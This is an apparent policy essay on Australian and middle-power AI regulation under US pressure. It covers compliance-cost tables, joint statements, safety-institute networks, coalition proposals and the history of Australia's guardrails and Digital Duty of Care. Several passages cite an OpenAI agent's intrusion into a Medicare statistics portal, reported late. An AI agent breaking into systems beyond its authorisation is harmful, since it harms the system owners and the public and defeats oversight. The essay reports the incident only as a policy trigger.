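The company can also offer a reduced product, for instance by withholding its newest model or switching off the features the law covers. This brings in less profit but may lower both costs. The company will sell the version with the highest π − C − P, or leave if that value is below zero, which is what it gets by leaving.

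Suppose a developer makes A$300 million a year in Australia. The figures below are invented, in millions of Australian dollars a year.

| Choice | π | C | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with a duty copied from California | 300 | 10 | 5 | 285 |
| Comply with a demanding new duty | 300 | 200 | 200 | −100 |
| Avoid the new duty with a reduced product | 120 | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

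The precedent cost of A$200 million in the second row assumes a 10% chance that complying would lead larger markets to adopt the demanding duty, which would cost the developer A$2 billion a year. The developer responds to the demanding duty by offering the reduced product. If the reduced product earned only A$25 million, the developer would leave the market instead.

The nudify services followed roughly this sequence. Their British provider left after the warning, and the services later relaunched under a new owner with added safeguards. In the same campaign, another provider ignored the regulator, an option that is missing from the table and would be a poor strategy for a company with a data centre under construction outside Sydney. eSafety formally directed the provider to comply within 14 days, after which eSafety could seek penalties and have search engines delist the site.

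Ministers cannot observe π, C or P, and the company has an incentive to understate π and exaggerate C and P. Lehane's remark is therefore useful despite its limits, because companies lobbying against a law more often hint that they might leave. But even if a threat to leave is real, the company's departure would not solve Australia's problem. The agent that broke into the health portal did not need Australian customers to do so, and a developer with no business in the country would have less reason to report the next intrusion or pay a fine for it.

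### Why copied duties are cheap

The first row of the table has low costs because the developer has already done most of the work for other markets. Siegmann and Anderljung reason that once companies comply with EU rules, another country can adopt equivalent ones with little extra burden on companies that serve both markets. Most of the expense is in setting up the compliance system. Suppose a developer spends A$50 million on building a testing programme, writing a safety framework and training staff to recognise reportable incidents, because California or the EU requires it. If Australia then asks for the same documents, the developer needs a local lawyer, a contact in Canberra and someone to send the files, which might cost A$2 million. The precedent cost is also close to zero, because the larger markets set the precedent.

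The saving disappears quickly if Australia words its rules differently. It could define an incident more broadly than California does, set a shorter deadline, or require an evaluator in Australia to repeat tests already run elsewhere. Any of these might be justified, but each would make a cheap duty more like those in the second row of the table.

A copied duty also adds less safety than an original one. It still helps Australia, because a report to Californian officials does not automatically reach the Australian government, and a Californian fine does not compensate Australians. The OpenAI intrusion was a failure of this kind. A copied duty to report to an Australian body may be most of what a government needs if its main worry is being told late.

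### Can a small country lead?

In the July speech, Albanese listed Australian ideas that other countries had taken up, including the secret ballot, once known abroad as the Australian ballot. He was answering the usual objection to acting alone, that Australia is too small to change how anyone builds AI. He put most emphasis on the ban on social media for children under 16, and said more than 20 nations had since implemented such limits or were doing so. A university newsletter published two weeks later also described countries around the world adopting the ban in different ways (UTS, 2026).

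Those countries copied a law, which is free to do, and none of them needed access to the Australian market. Siegmann and Anderljung call this the blueprint channel, and distinguish governments that copy a rule before its effects are known from those that wait for results. A small country can supply a blueprint just as well as a large one can, if other governments respect its drafting and its motives.

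Australia may not have influenced all 20 nations. As Siegmann and Anderljung point out, it is hard to tell whether one jurisdiction caused another to regulate or both were responding to the same need, and parents outside Australia were also worried about social media. Copying a law also does not guarantee results. More than a dozen countries modelled laws on the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, but the directive did not lead to much litigation in the EU itself, so the copies may have changed little in practice.

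Australia's claim to be early is also doubtful. Albanese called it "a first mover in this space" when he announced the frontier rules in November, but California and the EU had already legislated. In July he made the narrower and more plausible claim that Australia would be the first country to bring data centres, energy, water and copyright into a single national framework. On frontier safety, Australia looks more like one of the smaller jurisdictions that Siegmann and Anderljung expected to adopt European rules, with no large AI companies of their own to oppose them.

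If Australia wrote a new law, the prospect of other countries copying it would at first work against Australia. A company that expects them to follow has a larger P, and so has more reason to fight the law or leave than if only the Australian market were at stake. Once several countries have adopted the law, leaving all of them becomes expensive, but Australia would have to hold out until then.

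## The view that middle powers can act only together

Supporters of collective action accept that the United States can outlast any single ally in a dispute over AI, but they think it would have much more trouble with a group that together had enough customers, money and specialised industry. If several countries adopted the same law on the same day, none of them would have to hold out alone.

Take again the imaginary developer that earned A$300 million a year in Australia and responded to a demanding new duty by offering a reduced product. Suppose that n countries, each as profitable as Australia, adopt the duty together. Profits add up across countries, but the developer builds its compliance system only once, so the cost of complying stays at A$200 million. The cost of the precedent could rise or fall, and for simplicity it also stays at A$200 million here. In millions of Australian dollars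 a year, full compliance is worth

300n − 400

and the reduced product, which earns 120 in each country and costs 30 in all, is worth

120n − 30

With two countries, the developer still slightly prefers the reduced product, by 210 to 200. With three, it prefers to comply, by 500 to 330. The third country therefore changes the outcome for the other two, and if it drops out, the developer again prefers the reduced product.

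This calculation covers only common rules. Middle powers could also test models together, pool their computing power, build models jointly, or bargain with Washington as a bloc. A country with many consumers strengthens a common rule, but a bargaining bloc needs members that make something American AI companies cannot easily replace.

### Common rules

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on frontier AI on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text, with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Albanese signed, as did the leaders of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore. The statement makes three requests:

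1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

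No signatory promised to pass a law, contribute money or do anything by a set date. Even the mandatory testing appears in the request to companies, and the text does not specify who would make it mandatory. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement sets no technical thresholds and creates neither an agency nor a global testing regime. The statement also does not ask for a slowdown.

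Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained the decision to sign in a post reported in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He wrote that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation.

The signatories have not settled what kind of institution they want. According to enikos.gr's *AI*, Stubb would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but would leave its form open so that nobody rejects it merely for belonging to the UN. Støre hoped that the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, would take up the work. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. But when reporters asked whether Canada was leading these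 efforts, its AI minister talked about domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's research on safer AI.

On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Seven weeks later Albanese announced rules that would put much of the first two requests into Australian law. The joint statement may have given him some diplomatic cover, but the OpenAI intrusion alone is enough to explain the announcement.

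Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, said that the global agreement leaders want would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce existing European legislation and laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. This is a good objection to waiting for a treaty, but a weaker one to collective action in general, since a group of states made the European laws he wants enforced.

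Governments might not need identical laws. In a Cambridge research essay, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) uses "functional equivalence" to mean different legal and technical arrangements that produce equally good security and accountability. Australia could, for example, accept a safety evaluation a developer had already commissioned for the EU. This would give the developer most of the savings of a shared law without requiring the two parliaments to agree on a text.

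### Shared testing

Cooperation on testing is further along. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests models and advises on their risks, usually without the power to impose penalties. In 2024 several governments linked their institutes in a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

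The members met in Seoul in July 2026, where they demonstrated evaluation tools and discussed the difficulties of testing AI agents. They also completed their first joint guidance on best practice. Shared methods let a small institute spend its money on running tests instead of inventing them.

The network has also tested models jointly. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists tried common tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta that they could run without the company's help. But to test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the institutes would need the developer's consent or a law requiring access, and guidance on good testing provides neither.

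American membership makes the network poorly suited to resisting Washington. But it also lets Australian officials work with foreign testers without provoking the dispute that a joint regulator would. A partner institute might one day help them check a laboratory in the institute's own country.

### Shared computing and industry

Brookings wants middle powers to have enough AI capacity of their own that they can choose whether to rely on American AI. Under what it calls "modular sovereignty", governments would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing. Each country would keep control of its own applications, and all would still buy from American suppliers.

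Brookings proposes that middle powers concentrate on AI for hospitals, electricity grids, ports and similar systems, where a buyer may care more about who operates the AI, and under which country's law, than about its price. It does not propose another general-purpose chatbot, since near-frontier Chinese open-weight models are so cheap that spending heavily to reproduce one makes little commercial sense. Middle powers could not win on price in robotics either, because China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024.

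Public purchasing would create much of the demand. Public authorities in the EU spend roughly 2 trillion euros a year on goods, works and services, while the EU and its members have offered at most 10 billion euros for very large computing centres. Brookings suggests that European, Japanese and South Korean governments commit a share of their purchases to the joint effort and open their tenders to one another's suppliers. But it estimates the total cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, and concedes that the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

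Money alone would not be enough. Brookings contrasts Airbus, the European aircraft maker, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery, a balance sheet and customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no single party responsible for a product. After years of work, it had not produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

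Liu prefers small coalitions built around complementary strengths, and gives the optical components of advanced AI chips as an example. The French company Soitec, Israel's Tower Semiconductor, the American company Lumentum and Sweden's Sivers Semiconductors each specialise in a different part of that supply chain. The example shows well how countries can share a technology that none of them makes alone. It offers less reassurance that a coalition would protect them against Washington, because one of the four suppliers is American and all four are companies rather than governments.

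A country can also want reliable computing power without trying to match the American AI laboratories. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister compared computing power to the emergency supplies a country keeps so that nobody else can narrow its choices. She acknowledged that computers age and cannot be stored like grain, and said the policy had nothing to do with a race for frontier AI.

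None of this would make OpenAI report a break-in sooner. It would help a regulator only indirectly, because ministers who could keep hospitals running without an American model would have less to fear from enforcing a rule against its developer.

### A jointly built frontier model

Some researchers think that anything less than a frontier model would leave middle powers exposed. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), Bengio and his co-authors warned in a 2025 blueprint that countries that cannot develop such models or obtain the hardware to train them will have to choose "between dependence and weakness". Uppsala University (2026) describes a similar choice between adopting foreign systems, which risks restrictions and data theft, and limiting their use, which means falling behind economically and militarily.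 The proposed solution is for mid-sized economies, or "AI bridge powers", to pool computing power, energy, talent and data and build competitive models together.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates the cost of the idea. The essay followed the June export-control directive, which Leicht thinks cut allies off as a side effect of a domestic American concern about cyber security. Leicht argues that if the best models matter a great deal and the US government is this unpredictable, a country that wants certainty needs its own frontier system.

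Leicht roughly estimates that the project would cost $500 billion over four years. About $275–300 billion would pay for some 3 million chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell processors and the data centres to house them, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Another $25 billion would buy roughly half of the existing AI companies in the participating countries. Leicht warns that the computing figures could be far off. At $125 billion a year, the project would spend less than a fifth of what five American companies expect to invest in 2026, but those companies also have to serve billions of users.

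No venture capital market in these countries could provide that much money, so governments would have to pay most of it. They would own the company, which would otherwise be run much like a private AI laboratory. Each government would appoint a senior politician as "project czar" to help the engineers and ministers understand each other.

The project's most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given their relations with the United States and their need for its security guarantees. The three founders would have money, electricity and Dutch lithography, but they would still have to buy millions of processors that American companies design and that the US government could refuse to license.

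Leicht expects some readers to treat the essay as a plan and others as a demonstration that the plan could never work, and still regards deals with the United States as the best option. Leicht and Ball (2026) had earlier argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj objects that an all-or-nothing project like the one in Leicht's essay could discourage governments from trying anything, and recommends a smaller allied step first. The objection is fair, but Leicht is also right that a cheap project, though it may be worth having, would not replace American frontier models if the United States withdrew them.

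### Bargaining with chips, minerals and sites

Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers against building frontier AI and suggests they trade for access to it. Its proposal depends on the United States needing allied suppliers to stay ahead of China. Allies would keep supplying chips and chip-making equipment and support American foreign policy. In return, their companies would get American models on the same terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access.

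Allies could strengthen their position by hosting data centres, using American models widely and buying shares in the developers, so that a cut-off would also cost American companies money. If the United States still refused access, the allies would threaten to sell chips and equipment to China instead. Forethought admits this is far from anything politicians would currently consider.

Brookings disagrees about the threat. It argues that mutual dependence should make everyone more restrained, and that allies who used their positions to apply pressure would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

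The countries in such a group would have quite different things to withhold.

| Asset | Who controls it | Reach of US law | Main cost of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML and the Dutch government | Covers some equipment made with American technology | Lost sales and less new chip capacity in Taiwan and South Korea |
| Advanced chip manufacturing | TSMC and Taiwan's government | Can restrict sales to China of chips that rely on American technology | Loss of major American customers and danger to US military support |
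| High-bandwidth memory | Mainly South Korean companies and their government | Can restrict some sales to China | Lost business, some of it to an American competitor |
| Chip-making chemicals and wafers | Japanese companies and their government | Depends on the American technology in each product | Customers find or develop other suppliers |
| Minerals and data-centre sites | Private owners and Australian governments | Little over land and ore, but considerable over the processors in data centres | Lost investment and a quarrel over supply chains |

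American law applies to several of these assets, but it mainly forbids sales. The foreign direct product rules let the United States restrict goods made abroad with American technology, and Liu cites them in describing how the United States denied China chip-design software. The rules would be a serious obstacle to Forethought's suggestion of selling equipment to China, because a supplier that ignored them could lose access to the American parts and software it uses. Refusing to supply the United States is legally easier, since an export ban cannot force ASML to sell a machine.

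A refusal would work slowly, though, whereas the United States can have a model withdrawn in days. A Dutch embargo on chipmaking machines would affect American chip designers only by first hurting Taiwan, another member of the group. Taiwanese factories could also keep making chips with the machines they already have, at least for a while.

A country that uses its trade leverage may also lose it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by building up its own producers. Liu presents the episode as a warning about using trade as a weapon. It is also a warning about who would have to cooperate, because any group with real power over chips would need both Japan and South Korea, and Brookings reports that the two still have concerns about trust and technology transfer.

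Australia has the least to withhold. Leicht considers it an attractive host for computing, but says the same of Canada and Norway. Withholding minerals would be awkward because Australia signed a US-led supply-chain declaration in November. It would do better to demand guaranteed access to models as a condition of a new data centre, but that guarantee would bind only the developer. If Anthropic had promised Australia uninterrupted access to its models, the June directive would still have taken precedence under American law.

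Forethought recognises that an American promise might not last, because a United States with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might no longer need allied suppliers. Its more extreme suggestions are therefore "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if access ended, and AI designed to refuse any order to crush middle powers. Forethought concedes that the second would require the United States to hand over military and political power to AI irrevocably, which might seem insane to Americans. A government that hesitates to regulate OpenAI seems very unlikely to make either demand.

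Middle powers also have to choose what to bargain for. Forethought gives priority to access, although it thinks stronger middle powers might also press the United States and China to slow reckless development. An ally that uses its leverage to secure access has less left for defending a safety law, and American negotiators could ask it to soften the law in exchange for access.

### Separate deals with Washington

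The usual objection to all these plans is that each member can gain by leaving the group. Leicht asks whether Britain, for example, would turn down very large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. The United States would need to buy off only the members whose departure would make the group ineffective.

Suppose Australia's share in a joint model is worth A$10 billion and Australia still owes A$6 billion in contributions. Staying is then worth a net A$4 billion, so an American offer of A$5 billion is enough to tempt it away. Leicht proposes that members irrevocably commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance. Having already committed the A$6 billion, Australia would compare the offer with the full A$10 billion. This helps, but the United States could offer more, and treasuries would be wary of paying A$6 billion into something they could not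 leave.

Brookings proposes several safeguards. Members would receive access to shared computing and intellectual property in proportion to what they contributed, and would lose it if they stopped contributing. Major decisions would require a supermajority, so no single country could block them. Members could still do business with American or Chinese companies as long as they did not divert shared assets or undermine the group's security. The last provision is probably the most useful, because countries have less reason to leave a group that lets them keep their other partners.

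Washington may be less accommodating. The State Department's unsent letter against "duplicative initiatives" was apparently aimed at a new Chinese-led AI organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But the draft does not name China, and Brookings fears its wording could cover a purely middle-power project. So far the American framework has been easier to join. Pax Silica has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined despite France's initial opposition, but Japan, South Korea, Britain and France had not signed the September statement when it appeared.

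Common rules are less vulnerable to defection than a joint model. A government that wants to abandon a rule has to repeal or ignore its own law in public, and an EU member cannot repeal an EU regulation. A larger group can also lose some members and still be effective. In the example of the developer, a group of five countries could lose two and the developer would still comply.

A separate deal with the United States may also be worth less than it appears. The June directive applied to all foreign nationals, so coming from a close ally made no difference to a customer's access. This weakens the case for relying on American favour, though it is not enough on its own to persuade anyone to pay for an alternative.

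The three views disagree on four questions of fact: whether American pressure changes what allies legislate, whether the United States can cut off what they depend on, whether a national law can bind a developer abroad, and whether a small state can staff and fund a competent regulator. Following Washington looks prudent if the pressure works and a cut-off would do serious damage. A government can reasonably act alone if the threats are mostly empty, its law can bind the developer, and it can find people who understand the models. Acting together makes most sense if governments acting alone fall short on one or more of these points and combining their markets, suppliers or testers would fix the shortfall.

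## Australia's AI decisions since 2024 and the part the United States played

Australia has reversed its position on mandatory AI rules twice since 2024, so its record is useful for studying the effect of American pressure. Anthony Albanese's Labor government held office throughout, so a change of ruling party can't explain the reversals. His ministers proposed binding rules while Biden was president, dropped them in the first year of Trump's second term, and announced different ones while Trump was still in office.

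### Binding proposals under Biden

Ed Husic, then the industry and science minister, began working on AI regulation in mid-2023, when the United States was moving in the same direction. In an interview archived on the Department of Industry, Science and Resources website, Husic cited Biden's executive order as a "major movement by the US" towards AI safety.

In September 2024 he proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The magazine RUSSH gives self-driving cars and software that sifts job applications as examples. According to a ministerial transcript from the department, the main duties of organisations that developed or deployed such systems would be to assess and plan for the risks, test the systems and be open about how they had done this. They would also have to make clear when people were dealing with AI, let a person take over at any moment and hold someone accountable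 for safety problems.

Husic left open whether the government would amend existing laws, pass a framework law to guide those amendments, or write an Australian AI act. The government gave the public four weeks to comment.

The government's stated reasons were domestic. According to the department's release, *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, Australians had asked for stronger regulation in a consultation the year before, and businesses had asked for clarity. The release also cited an industry estimate that generative AI could add A$45 billion to A$115 billion a year to the economy by 2030, so ministers did not think they were choosing safety over growth.

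In November 2024, the final report of a Senate committee's inquiry into the adoption of AI favoured a single act, the most ambitious of the three legal options (Middleton, 2026, *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*). Tony Sheldon, a Labor senator and former union leader, chaired the inquiry. An election was approaching, and the government put off its decision until afterwards.

Of the four explanations for an ally's policy matching Washington's, agreement alone is enough to explain Australia's while Biden was president. His administration also wanted safer AI, so Australian ministers faced no threat from Washington and had little reason to fear one. But Australia had not yet settled for voluntary guidance when Trump took office, so its later retreat could be a sign of his influence.

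### The retreat of 2025

In January 2025 Husic said the work was in "the final stages". Trump rescinded Biden's order the same month. Early that year, Riley reported in *Husic’s AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump* that the government had paused the guardrails, and attributed the pause to the American administration heading in the opposite direction.

During the election campaign, Husic still promised that a re-elected government would prioritise the guardrails, despite the retreat from regulation in the United States and the European Union, according to InnovationAus' *Husic says AI regulation a priority for re-elected govt*. Labor won in May, but Husic lost his ministry in a factional deal. Tim Ayres replaced him, and Albanese gave responsibility for AI to Andrew Charlton, an economist with a background in business and technology.

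That August, the Australian government's own economic advisory body, the Productivity Commission, recommended pausing the guardrails while officials looked for gaps in existing law. It wanted AI-specific laws only as "a last resort" (Startup Daily, 2025). According to the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026), the commission reasoned that laws applying to any technology would be less likely to discourage innovation.

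Charlton met the frontier AI companies in Seattle and San Francisco on a trip that began on 11 August. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, then said that a review of gaps in the law would come before any AI act, according to InnovationAus' *News Wrap*. By 20 August, Startup Daily had reported that the government would drop the idea of a dedicated act and that Labor's MPs had split over it.

The National AI Plan, which the government published on 2 December 2025, did not include the guardrails. In its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), ministers said they would rely on existing laws because these were flexible, drew on regulators' expertise and allowed a quick response to particular harms. They also promised not to "hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. The plan provided for an AI Safety Institute and strongly emphasised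 attracting data centres. Reuters, in a report carried by TimesLIVE, described it as a step back from earlier plans for tougher rules.

Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, complains that the government abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation". He points out that the government's own consultation had found existing laws inadequate. The plan's reasons were respectable, and the Productivity Commission had already made much the same case. But ministers did not explain why they now disagreed with two and a half years of their own work, which left room for others to suggest a reason.

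### Husic's claim that Australia "blinked"

The most direct evidence of American influence comes from Husic. In June 2026 he told Four Corners, the investigative programme of Australia's public broadcaster, that "we blinked in the face of Donald Trump". He said Trump and Elon Musk were already criticising the government over its social media laws, and it had seen how prominent Americans treated the head of eSafety, so it decided to "duck that fight" over AI. Ayres told the programme that the policy shift had nothing to do with the Trump administration, according to ABC News (2026).

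Husic is describing anticipation of a US reaction. He was the responsible minister until May 2025, so he was well placed to know why the guardrails stalled before the election. His account is weaker evidence about the final decision, which others made seven months after he left. They also dropped his policy, which gives him an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that they lost their nerve to the explanation that they found better arguments.

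Husic had also complained of obstacles at home. InnovationAus reported that in June 2025 he blamed "hard heads" in the Treasury for holding back Australian technology and said he was unsure whether an AI act would come in that parliamentary term. His complaint about the Treasury concerned technology policy in general and doesn't contradict what he said a year later, but it suggests that an AI act would have faced some resistance in Canberra whoever was US president.

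Ayres defended the government's record by citing the under-16s social media ban as proof that it would regulate large technology companies. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Parliament passed the ban in late 2024, before Trump took office, and keeping a law is easier than introducing a new one. The ban is also consistent with Husic's claim that the dispute over social media had made ministers unwilling to start another. A government may well limit its disputes with Washington to the policies it cares about most.

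Riley reported the pause before Husic lost his job and before the Productivity Commission gave its advice, so neither can have caused it. Trump's return could have, but so could the approaching election, since the government had decided before Trump's inauguration to wait for the election. The new ministers and the commission's advice explain fairly well why nobody restarted the work afterwards.

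An open American threat is a poor explanation for Australia's retreat from the guardrails. *Trump Squares Off with Brussels Over its Digital Rulebook* (Scott, 2025) reports that in late August 2025 Trump wrote that he would impose "substantial additional tariffs" on countries that kept digital taxes, legislation, rules or regulations. The Australian press had already reported the retreat by then. The 10% tariff that the United States put on Australian exports in April was part of a worldwide scheme. Neither Husic, in his remarks to Four Corners, nor Middleton, in her history of the policy, mentions an American objection to the guardrails themselves.

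The timing of trade talks is more suggestive of American influence. In the same plan that left out the guardrails, the government said it had agreed to develop a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, covering cooperation and investment in AI and quantum technology. Ministers negotiating such a deal would have had a reason to avoid antagonising the United States. But the government would have been just as willing to sign if it had dropped the guardrails on its economists' advice, so the timing does not show that the United States influenced the decision.

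Competition for investment could explain part of the retreat. Middleton says the AI companies made their first approaches by early 2025 and wanted favourable treatment on land, law, energy and water. Industry sources told Four Corners in 2026 that Anthropic wanted 5 gigawatts of new computing capacity by 2030 and eventually 20. Anthropic would not comment on the figures. Alan Finkel, a former Australian chief scientist, said 20 gigawatts would mean increasing the country's electricity output by roughly 60%.

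In October 2025, however, ministers refused the copyright exception that technology companies had lobbied for, and they kept refusing after the national plan came out. Chris Johnson wrote that the government had given business what it wanted by pausing the guardrails (Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*), but on copyright it sided with Australian artists and media companies instead.

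The claim that the United States influenced the 2025 retreat is therefore unproven. Husic's testimony makes it plausible that fear of Trump contributed, especially to the delay at the start of the year. The evidence for the domestic explanation is stronger, because the Productivity Commission publicly recommended what the government then did.

### The return to mandatory rules in 2026

Albanese reversed the policy again in a speech on 15 July 2026. White & Case calls this a significant shift from voluntary instruments to a mandatory framework. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* quotes Albanese as saying it had been "only natural" until then to deal with AI issue by issue and sector by sector. Kimberlee Weatherall, who co-directs a centre on AI governance at the University of Sydney, was not surprised by the change and told the same outlet that voluntary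 standards "aren't doing a lot".

Middleton describes several domestic pressures on the prime minister. State governments were competing for data centres, unions wanted protection for workers and artists, and Labor's members were divided ahead of its national conference. Senior people in the government had read a global survey in which Australians were among the least trusting of AI, and a January 2026 study in which Australians said they wanted guardrails. Many had also read Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and human dignity, which Albanese, a Catholic, has cited repeatedly. SBS adds that the speech followed months of pressure from the technology industry and from people worried about AI's economic effects.

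American behaviour also seems to have influenced Australia's decisions, but in the opposite direction to what Husic described. After the June export-control directive, Australia, despite its Five Eyes membership, was not on the list of permitted users of Anthropic's Mythos model until Trump eased the restriction. Middleton thinks the episode strengthened a belief in Canberra that Australia had to protect its interests more aggressively.

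Australia was still competing for investment. Besides working on the mandatory standards, the new Office of AI is supposed to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. Albanese evidently wanted to regulate the data centres without deterring companies from building them.

In November the government also decided to legislate for frontier AI companies, citing the OpenAI agent's intrusion into a Medicare statistics portal. According to ACS, Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" and said he had told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the same. Ayres, who took part in the announcement, had said in June that he was not yet persuaded that an act developed in 2026 could meet the challenges of 2027. The intrusion is the most likely reason his position changed.

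Domestic politics explains the move to compulsory duties much better than American pressure or competition for investment does. Neither of those would lead a government to make duties like those in the voluntary White House Accord compulsory.

The 2026 rules differ from the 2024 guardrails. *Australia's new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens*, an article in Pearls and Irritations, objected to the July framework because it left out the protections that mattered most to ordinary people, such as meaningful human oversight of AI decisions. The November proposal does not obviously restore them, because it concerns frontier companies, while the guardrails would also have covered an Australian employer that used AI to reject job applicants. Sheldon no longer thinks a single act is the best option, and told Middleton that he had learned a great deal since his committee reported.

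The government dropped rules that would have burdened Australian businesses along with American ones, then proposed rules that fall mostly on American developers. A government mainly worried about Trump would have been more likely to do the reverse, so this is evidence against the view that fear of Washington has guided Australian policy throughout. Husic may still be right about early 2025, when Australia was hoping to escape American tariffs and ministers had no OpenAI intrusion to respond to.

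### The Digital Duty of Care

Australia passed another technology law, the Digital Duty of Care, in November 2026, after the American government had publicly objected to it by name more than once. The law is therefore a clearer test of American pressure than any of the AI decisions.

The law is partly about AI. Before the bill appeared, ministers put it first in a list of AI safety priorities, saying it would make AI companies responsible for building in safety and dealing with potential harm in advance, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. It was to cover services including generative AI, social media, games, search engines and app stores, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The law also lets social media users opt out of algorithms that choose what they see.

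Australia's digital duty of care had domestic origins. A statutory review of the Online Safety Act found that the country's framework no longer kept pace with the online world, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). The EU and Britain had already passed similar laws.

The government released a draft on 8 September 2026, and the White House reacted within a day. Its spokesman Kush Desai told the Australian Financial Review that Trump had "unequivocally warned trading partners" against digital taxes, fines and "other forms of extortion" aimed at American technology companies. Anika Wells, the communications minister, replied that no American official had contacted her office, and Albanese said his government decided policy in the national interest. The Straits Times' *Australia sees no threat to US ties after White House criticism*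 reports this exchange and also says that a US congressional committee had called on Australia's online safety regulator to testify about censoring Americans.

The US Embassy in Canberra published a formal submission on 22 September, the last day of the Department of Infrastructure's consultation on the draft. Rebel News' *US Ambassador warns Labor* (2026), from a partisan outlet hostile to the law, quotes it at length. The Embassy had "serious concerns" about the duty and made three main objections:

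- a government could use a vague definition of harm to suppress opinions it disliked;
- most of the affected platforms were American and served American users alongside Australian ones, so an Australian rule could restrict speech in the United States;
- the costs would fall disproportionately on American companies.

It also objected to the opt-out from algorithmic feeds, as The Queenslander's *‘Censorship’: US urges overhaul to social media laws* (2026) reports.

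Some of this was standard American language. Three weeks earlier, the US mission in London had expressed "serious concerns" about a British plan to make trusted news sources more prominent online, and had warned of "viewpoint-based censorship" there too, according to The Straits Times' *US concerned with British media reforms*. American diplomats seem to have applied a general position to each country's proposal. The Embassy's objections were no doubt sincere, but they are weak evidence that Washington was preparing to punish Australia in particular.

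The House of Representatives passed the bill in October by 96 votes to 38. Labor had no majority in the Senate, so on 24 November it made a deal with the Greens, a smaller party that wanted a tougher law. Under the deal, people would gain the right to sue companies in Australian courts, and the maximum fine would rise from about A$109 million to 5% of global revenue. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* says the higher of the two figures will apply. For a company with US$200 billion in global revenue, the limit rose from about US$72 million to US$10 billion, roughly 140 times as much.

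The US ambassador, David Brat, met Wells the same day and then posted that vague definitions of harm, backed by such fines, would "push platforms to censor lawful speech". He also described the United States as Australia's largest foreign investor and said it was concerned about disproportionate burdens on American companies, WFTV reported. This reminded Australians that they had American investment to lose, though Brat did not threaten to withdraw it.

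Wells said the two governments were "ironing out" their differences but that neither would back down, according to The Straits Times' *US criticises Australia social media law as harming free speech*. The next day, the Senate passed the bill 36 to 23 and the House passed the amended version 97 to 43, according to WSOC-TV's *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*.

The law became considerably harsher after the American government objected to it. The Greens demanded this in return for their votes and Labor agreed, so it was not quite an act of defiance. But it shows that ministers would rather accept a penalty they knew Washington disliked than lose the bill. If they had feared serious retaliation, they could have let the bill stall in the Senate and blamed the Greens.

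Reports of the law's passage mention no American penalty, but this is weak evidence that none will follow. A tariff decision could take months, and by early December the law had been in place for barely a week. The United States also has options besides tariffs, such as the visa restrictions it has placed on foreigners it accuses of censoring Americans. When Washington announced those restrictions, Australia's foreign affairs department said only that it was "closely monitoring" the matter, according to The Nightly's *Australian embassy closely monitoring US move to ban foreigners ‘censoring’ Americans*.

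### The under-16s ban and the news levy

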